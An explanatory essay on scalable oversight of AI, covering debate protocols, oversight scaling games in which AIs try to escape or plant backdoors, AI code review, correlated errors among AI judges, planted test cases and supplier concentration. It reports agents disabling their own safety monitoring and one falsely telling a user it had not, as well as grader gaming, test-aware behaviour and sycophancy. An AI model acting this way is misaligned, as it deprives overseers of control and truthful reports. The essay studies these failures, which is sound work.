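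The best theoretical reason for optimism is that a weak checker can sometimes verify the work of a much stronger machine. Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind person, and somebody claims they have different colours. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the other person can only guess, and will be right half the time. After 20 right answers in a row, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the balls differ, because a cheat would have less than a one in a million chance of guessing correctly every time.

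Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The checker relies on asking questions that the other side can't predict. Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker with modest computing power can use this method to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if solving the problem would take longer than the age of the universe.

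In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version for AI, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge. In a simplified form, with a claim that the city's million invoices are all in order, it goes like this:

1. One AI defends the claim, and the other says it is false.
2. The defender splits the claim in two: the first 500,000 invoices are in order, and so are the rest.
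3. The challenger picks the half it says is false.
4. The defender splits that half again, and they continue until one invoice is left.
5. The judge reads that invoice and decides who was right.

Narrowing a million invoices down to one takes 20 rounds of halving, and the judge reads only that one. If the claim is false, it must be false for at least one half in every round, so a challenger who knows where the bad invoice is can always steer the debate to it. If the claim is true, the challenger ends up pointing at a good invoice and loses. Irving and colleagues hoped that AI systems trained to win such debates would learn to tell the truth, because they assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

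In a test of the idea on images of handwritten digits, the judge was a small program that received only six pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 88.9% of the time when two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debates in which two language models argued over the answer to a question about a story the judge couldn't see. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. However, the debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story, which gave the honest side evidence the judge could trust. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate helped less reliably when the judge had the same information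 as the debaters.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The debate about the invoices works because the challenger knows which invoice is bad. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran trial debates between people and, in 2020, described what happens when the challenger doesn't know. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest defender claims that a certain 600-digit number has no factors other than one and itself. A standard test can show in seconds that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal a factor. The defender then splits the claim in two, saying that there are no factors in the lower part of the range and none in the upper part. One of these claims must be false, but the challenger can't tell which, because no known method can find the factors of such a number. The challenger can only guess, and after many rounds it will almost certainly have led the judge to a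 range that contains no factors, so the defender wins with a false claim.

In this example the honest side could show the judge the test, but many arguments can't be settled that way. Suppose an AI system defends a budget forecast with 1,000 steps that each look reasonable, and the challenger is sure the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. If only one step is wrong, a judge who checks one at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The judge also can't reject every argument that draws this complaint, because a dishonest challenger could make the same complaint about a sound forecast. This can happen without the deliberate concealment involved in a padded invoice, since the defender may not know where the flaw is either.

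Later versions of debate deal with parts of the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that gives guarantees for "doubly-efficient" debate, in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computing to win, however much its opponent has. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The challenger gives each step a probability of being true, and the defender has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If the conclusion is false, an honest challenger can spread its doubt over all 1,000 steps without having to find the flaw.

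Their proof assumes that the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities don't change it. This seems a fair assumption for a forecast that rests on many independent pieces of evidence. It fails for a long chain of deductions. If each of 1,000 steps has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, there is only a 37% chance that all of them hold.

### When the overseen system is stronger

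*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an overseer's chances of success fall as the system it oversees becomes more capable than it is. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers must identify a secret killer from what everyone says. In Debate, a judge must pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, an attacker hides a malicious function in a program that the Guard then inspects. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

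Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A Guard with score *E*<sub>G</sub> beats a Houdini with score *E*<sub>H</sub> with probability

1/(1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A Guard wins 50% of the time when its score equals Houdini's, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Each model also has a general score from a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted a line for each game to show how much a model's skill as Guard or Houdini rises with its general score.

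They applied these lines to nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each succeed together only 73% of the time. But smaller steps are also easier, and the best number of steps depends on the game. With the best number, and a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, the estimated chances of success were:

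| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

These are estimates from fitted lines rather than records of games. Some of the games went better for the overseers. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. Cleverer attackers were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but a working one was no more likely to get past the Guard. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped Guards more than it helped Houdinis. The models were also following instructions to misbehave, and they date from early 2025 or before, so the estimates are weak evidence about today's systems. The more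 durable result is that the type of task matters a great deal. An overseer who can choose how to check a system should look for a task in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system.

Engels and colleagues also calculate that if each new generation of systems brings a 10% risk of an irreversible oversight failure, the chance of still being in control drops below half at the seventh generation.

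### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies already have this problem. Most require a programmer to approve each change another programmer makes, and AI now writes many of the changes. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the number of changes submitted per developer each month at Meta was 51% higher than a year earlier, and that the average change was 106% longer. Each developer was therefore submitting about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

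The most detailed evidence comes from a study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises. They followed 720,542 engineers at 655 companies from January 2021 to August 2026 and compared companies before and after they adopted AI coding agents, using the fact that they did so at different times:

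| After adopting AI agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The rise in finished tasks was only borderline significant. By these figures, review labour rose almost exactly as much as the amount of code, so a line of code took about as much human effort to review as before, even though 79% of the companies had adopted AI review tools. People still did most of the reviewing. 83% of reviews came from somebody who already knew that part of the program, and a company can't quickly hire more such people.

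This is mostly good news about oversight. Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to approve changes without reading them, and admits that the study found the opposite at these companies. Reviewers took longer and wrote more comments, and quality held up as far as bug reports can measure it. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, described an earlier version of the study that also found no apparent loss of quality. But companies that pay to analyse their own engineering are probably more careful than most, and bug reports don't measure outages. Faros AI, which sells similar analysis, found in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs per developer.

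AI review may help less than companies hope. Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. The developers with the longest queues may have been the keenest to try the tools, so this doesn't prove the tools are useless. Those surveyed thought it more useful for authors to check their own AI-written code first, and for reviewers to save their attention for the design and purpose of a change.

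The queue also gives companies a strong reason to weaken review. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A manager who sees approval times fall can't easily tell whether reviewers have better tools or have stopped reading. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, funded by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones.

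Software companies suffer from their own bugs, which is why those in the Harvard study moved so much labour from coding to review. A city's bad purchases hurt the public, which can't reassign the city's staff from buying asphalt to checking the purchases.

### The Flash Crash

Machines were doing most of the trading in financial markets well before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% and recovered within roughly half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Some shares in large companies traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

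Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their explanation on 30 September, nearly five months later. At 2:32 pm an investment company had started to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers hold contracts for seconds, bought many of these contracts and then began trading them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Because the program's sales were tied to trading volume, this extra trading made it sell faster.

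Each program did what its owner had built it to do, but together they caused harm. No one had designed the combination or was monitoring it. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar could happen with AI systems across a whole economy.

The explanation took so long largely because the SEC had no single record of the market. Its staff had to collect data from dozens of exchanges and firms and reconcile their clocks, since clocks that differed by a fraction of a second could reverse the order of events. Reading the data faster would have helped only after that work was done. The resulting account was still incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the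 crash.

Stopping the fall in futures was far simpler than explaining it. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, and when it resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Rost suggests that when systems outpace their overseers, the power to intervene from outside remains more effective than oversight that requires people to follow the system's reasoning. The pause fits that pattern. A city could likewise halt its purchasing agents whenever their spending jumped, and work out the reason afterwards. A five-second pause does little harm, but halting agents that run a hospital's supplies could be dangerous.

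### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the record it had lacked. The Consolidated Audit Trail collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options, usually by the next morning. Brokers began reporting to it in June 2020, a decade after the Flash Crash, and the system wasn't complete until 2024. It still leaves out futures, so it wouldn't contain the sale that set off the crash.

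The planners expected the central database to take in about 58 billion records a day and cost at most $55 million a year to run. By the mid-2020s it was taking in several hundred billion records a day, and its annual budget was about $250 million. At 400 billion records a day, the volume was seven times the plan, so each record cost about a third less than expected even though the budget was four and a half times as large. Brokers and exchanges spend far more on supplying the data. In 2016 the SEC estimated that cost at $1.7 billion a year across the industry.

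The record has made investigations easier. When shares in the video game retailer GameStop soared in January 2021, SEC staff could use it to see which kinds of accounts were buying. But their report came out almost nine months later, in October. Some of that time went to interpretation and to agreeing on what a public agency should say, and a database doesn't speed up either.

Everyone who invests gains from orderly markets, and the exchanges and brokers have argued for years over who should pay to keep them orderly. In 2023 the SEC approved a fee on each trade, split equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange. Exchanges could pass their share on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a brokers' association sued. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement because the SEC hadn't justified letting brokers bear the whole cost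 and had relied on an outdated cost estimate.

A levy such as a fee on each trade could let oversight grow as fast as the activity it covers. The SEC could attempt one because it already had legal power over every exchange and broker. No public body has comparable power over everyone who runs AI agents, and the firms that would pay have the same reason to sue as the exchanges and brokers.

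## Can AI systems be relied on to oversee other AI systems?

Suppose the city sets aside 5% of its budget for purchasing agents to fund an AI monitor that reads every purchase and reports the suspicious ones. The residents now depend on the monitor, so somebody has to check that it works. A second AI system could do that, but then somebody has to check the second system, and so on.

Using AI monitors to check other monitors need not cost much in computing. If every monitor costs 5% as much to run as the system it checks, even an endless series would add less than 5.3% to the cost of running the agents. But AI systems that check only one another could all be wrong together, so eventually someone the residents trust has to compare the results with the facts. That person needs a salary, and every resident benefits from the work whether or not they help pay for it, so the free-rider problem returns.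 The check is also easy to put off, because a monitor that reports nothing looks the same whether the agents are honest or the monitor is broken.

### Three monitors with one blind spot

The city could run several monitors and hope that each catches what the others miss. If three monitors each miss 10% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1% of problems (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

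Now suppose a shared blind spot makes all three miss the same 5% of problems. Each still misses 10% overall, so each misses about one in nineteen of the remaining problems. The share that all three miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 5.01%.

| Number of monitors | All miss it, if mistakes are unrelated | All miss it, with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
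| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | practically never | 5.00% |

If the agents make 10,000 faulty purchases a year, three unrelated monitors let 10 through, while three with the blind spot let through about 500. Testing each monitor separately wouldn't reveal the difference, since each catches 90% either way. Cheaper AI doesn't help much, because however many monitors with the blind spot the city buys, they will still miss at least 5% of the faulty purchases.

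Even a fairly poor checker would help if it had different weaknesses. A clerk who misses 30% of all problems, including 30% of those in the blind spot, would cut the share that gets through from 5% to 1.5%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Correlated error is the tendency of several overseers to miss the same thing because they share training, data or makers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured it using multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a second collection, of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

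Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both were wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for which company made them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they do so on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives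 to each answer. Across 130 models, similarity rose with ability, even between models from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this, and the cause is still unclear.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what shared errors cost a panel. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

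independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the panel's best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though chance alone would produce fewer than one such question. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors slightly more alike.

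Some of these errors may be defensible, because an answer was scored as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. But even on questions where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine models together were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Newer models aren't obviously better at avoiding shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, when one of them is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time. The three models together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

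Even so, their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for a panel of five smaller models whose errors had much less in common. A city choosing a single monitor should usually take the most accurate one, but it shouldn't treat agreement between two similar monitors as much extra evidence.

### Models that judge their own work

If the city's monitor runs on the same model as its purchasing agents, it may be too lenient with them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Eight recent models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

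All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced this bias slightly. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

A model can favour its own answers without recognising its own writing. If it wrongly classifies a drug as safe, it will recommend the drug and then approve an answer that recommends it. Self-preference can therefore be seen as partly an extreme case of correlated error, since two copies of the same model share more blind spots than two different models do.

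The bias also extends to similar models. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores than their accuracy explained.

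Self-preference varies widely between models and tasks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in every model it tested that handles both images and text, but it was weak in GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, used three leading models to grade responses that included their own and found no strong pattern of favouritism. Its conclusions about which models were safer changed little across grading methods, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. A city could therefore test its own monitor for the bias instead of assuming it, though using an unrelated model is a sensible precaution that costs little.

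### When agents weaken the monitoring

Monitors make mistakes, and the systems they watch can also interfere with them. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent incidents in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and that one later falsely told a user it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence (roughly, trying too hard to finish the job) but says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

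Google reported a better result the same month. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) write that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

These reports don't show that one company's models are safer than the other's. It is hard to estimate from two incidents how often such failures happen without knowing how many tasks the agents completed, and a company that looked less carefully or published less would appear to have a better record. Google's tests are reassuring about the temptations its staff thought of. OpenAI's incidents happened during ordinary work, which such tests may not resemble, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

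A drop in alerts is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated versions of internal coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely explanation is that Astra behaved better, as OpenAI had trained it to do. But the number of flags would also fall if the monitoring caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour.

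Accountants have an old rule that the person who spends the money shouldn't also keep the books. The equivalent for AI is that an agent shouldn't be able to change the system that monitors it, however it interprets its instructions. OpenAI says it is working to make its monitoring harder for models to disable. This protection doesn't require knowing why the agents behaved as they did.

### What happens to the supervisors' skills

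If the regress has to end with a person, that person must be able to tell when the AI is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the same concern as Chan and colleagues, that people lose this ability when they stop doing the work themselves. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that AI drafted may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. By this argument, better AI can weaken oversight, because people hand it more work and have fewer chances to see it fail.

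European data protection law already limits decisions made solely by machines, and regulators have said that a token human review doesn't satisfy the law. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data. But it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a reviewer has the authority than to confirm that the reviewer would still notice a mistake.

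The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the results for procedures that the doctors carried out without AI:

| | Procedures | Share in which doctors found a growth |
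|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

At the later rate, doctors would find growths in 60 fewer patients per thousand. The fall is unlikely to be chance, but it may not all be due to lost skill, because the patients could have differed between the two periods and doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. The review found no other study that measured this kind of loss directly.

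AI may also teach skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that doctors who had trained with AI assistance did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so it is weaker evidence than the Polish study. Both results could still be right, because a beginner may learn what a growth looks like from a machine that points to it, while an expert who already knows may stop looking as hard.

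*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Supervising AI depends mainly on thinking skills like these.

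People can also miss errors that they have the skill to catch. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots wrongly trusted the automation, with error rates of about 55%, even though they had access to the information they needed. Practice alone may not fix this, because the pilots' mistake was not checking that information.

The article recommends that workers regularly practise without AI, as pilots do without autopilot. This seems sensible, but it is expensive. Detection and interpretation in the road inquiry cost $37,500 by hand and $375 with AI, so doing one inquiry by hand for practice would cost as much as doing a hundred with AI. As AI gets cheaper, practice becomes a larger share of the total cost. Managers under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut it, and the loss of skill might not show for years.

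### Making overseers less alike

There is only weak evidence that buying monitors from different companies, the simplest response to correlated error, works. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel was equivalent to slightly fewer independent judges than before. Using a different supplier still helps guard against favouritism and faults that affect only one company's models.

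Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones can improve its judgments. Hossain and colleagues added five small models, which were right only about two-thirds of the time, to a panel of six leading ones. The panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5% on one test and from 67% to 71% on another. These gains are modest, and on the first test a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better than the mixture. But they support the idea that a less able checker can add something if it makes different mistakes.

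The best reliable method among the more sophisticated ways of counting votes closed only 11% of the gap between the accuracy of Kohli's panel and what independent judges would have achieved. If all the monitors miss a faulty purchase, weighting their votes differently can't reveal it.

### Planted cases and spot checks

The city could also find out what its monitors miss by planting faulty purchases among the real ones. Airports test their staff this way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted cases measure how often all the monitors miss the same fault, so the city doesn't have to assume that their errors are unrelated. If three monitors all miss the same 5% of faults, 100 planted faults that resemble the real ones have a better than 99% chance of including at least one that all three miss.

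Kim and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against known answers because their results show that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones. Hossain and colleagues likewise use a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors the judges share. They also used these examples to choose between ways of combining votes, but on eight outside datasets the procedure chose an ordinary majority vote every time. So there is good evidence that known answers reveal shared errors but less evidence that they lead to better verdicts, and someone still has to find a monitor that doesn't make the same errors.

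Human spot checks, such as an official sampling raw logs, are slow to find rare faults. But they can find kinds of faults that tests with planted faults miss because nobody thought to plant them. The two methods work best together, and the person doing the spot check should reach a verdict before seeing the AI's, to avoid simply agreeing with it.

Replacing the AI panel with people wouldn't remove correlated error. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison is also biased in people's favor, because it counted whatever most annotators chose as correct, even when most of them were wrong. Auditors who went to the same schools and read the same manuals presumably share blind spots too. The best argument for keeping people involved is that their mistakes may differ from those of AI,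 even if they make more of them.

Planted cases also make it cheaper to end the regress. Like a random sample, the set doesn't have to grow with the number of purchases, and one good set could serve every city that uses the same monitors. But the set has to stay secret, because a company could train its models on published cases. Somebody also has to keep replacing the cases as models and frauds change. Every city would benefit from that work, so each would have a reason to let another city pay for it.

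## What follows if a few companies supply society's oversight tools?

A city that wants AI monitors needs a supplier, and three companies dominate the business market for language models. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on calling language models from their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share is 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its figures cover businesses rather than auditors or regulators.

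American competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. They call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 4,067, although the authorities might not treat this spending as a single market.

The market looks less lopsided when measured by customers instead of dollars. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks American businesses that manage their spending through the company Ramp. In October, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Since only 56.8% paid for any AI at all, at least half of the AI customers must have paid both.

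The main alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Menlo puts these models at 19% of business use but only 4% of spending. Price explains nearly all of that difference. A Chinese news report on the same research, 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), gives the average price per million tokens as $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of use would account for about 4% of spending. The supply of open models is concentrated too. Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%.

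### How far open-weight models trail

Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December and published a comparison with its rivals. The French company Mistral makes Large 4, and Anthropic makes Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model.

| Test (higher is better) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
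| Amazon's private tasks of very long duration | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 |
| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| Public test of professional work (AutomationBench-AA) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 69.5 |

Ergo and Kimi beat Opus on both public tests but score far below it on the private ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar invoices.

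None of these tests measures auditing. The closest task with good evidence is finding and exploiting flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag there at 6 to 7 months, compared with 4 months for general ability. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on cyberattack tasks. It scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

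Open models offset some of this by being cheaper. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo costs about a tenth as much per task as Opus 5.5 on Amazon's coding test. Ergo fails more often, so each task it solves costs about an eighth as much.

A six-month lag may not matter to a city checking invoices, because last year's model could already compare prices. The lag matters more if a contractor uses the newest closed model to make its false documents consistent, or if the monitor has to follow purchasing agents that run on such a model.

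### Refusing access

A supplier has power over an overseer who relies on its models because it can refuse access, set the price and terms, change the models, and influence what they flag or play down.

Anthropic used the first of these in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, and limited access to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That month Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

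Anthropic had a good reason, and the general public waited only about two months. But a private company decided who could use one of the best tools for inspecting software, and a researcher who wanted to check a water utility's control system had no right to access. The later safeguards could affect the same researcher, because a request to test a system for weaknesses looks much like a request to attack it.

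Governments can also cut customers off from a supplier. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March. An agency's internal watchdog that had built its fraud checks on Claude would have had to replace them, even though the dispute was not about auditing.

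Access to AI tools can fail without anyone intending it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

There is no well-documented case of an AI company cutting off an auditor because of what the auditor found. A similar case occurred in 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site. Facebook said the researchers had broken its rules on collecting data and that it was protecting users' privacy. The researchers had collected the advertisements from volunteers who agreed to share them.

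### Raising the price and changing the model

Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output for Kimi K3, up from $4 for its previous model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models. K3 was much larger and used fewer tokens for the same work, so the higher price partly reflected better quality. Twitter, now X, is a clearer example of how a price increase can stop oversight work. It had long given researchers free access to its data, but in 2023 it ended that access and offered large-scale packages that started at $42,000 a month. Many projects that tracked false claims and automated accounts had to stop because few universities could pay.

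Terms of use can also limit an overseer. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models. A city that trained a small, cheap monitor on a closed model's verdicts might break those terms, depending on what the supplier counts as competition.

Changes to a model can be harder to notice than a price rise. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and ChatGPT began to flatter users and praise bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said its tests had missed the problem. That August, bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. At its peak, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because its evaluations didn't show the problems users were reporting.

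Neither company meant to weaken anybody's oversight, but the effect on an auditor could be the same as if it had. Suppose a city's agents make 1,000 faulty purchases every year and its monitor catches 90% of them. If an update cuts this to 70%, alerts fall from 900 to 700, and the city appears to have reduced its faults by 22%. Suppliers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which prevents this problem until the supplier retires that version. An auditor can also test the monitor on the same planted faults after every update.

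### Do models go easy on their makers?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, once changed what its Grok chatbot would report about Musk. In February 2025 users discovered that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and removed the instruction.

Users caught that case by getting Grok to reveal its instructions. A tendency that comes from training is much harder to see. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for one by giving 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories, each reflecting badly on one of those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 ways, for example whether the article was right or what it implied about the chief executive. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was.

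A company's models might sound positive about it because they are positive about every company, or because its scandals are milder. Finke and Casper adjusted for both and measured the positivity that remained. A score of 1 on their scale would mean that a company's models always gave the most favourable answers about that company and the least favourable about all the others.

| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
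|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

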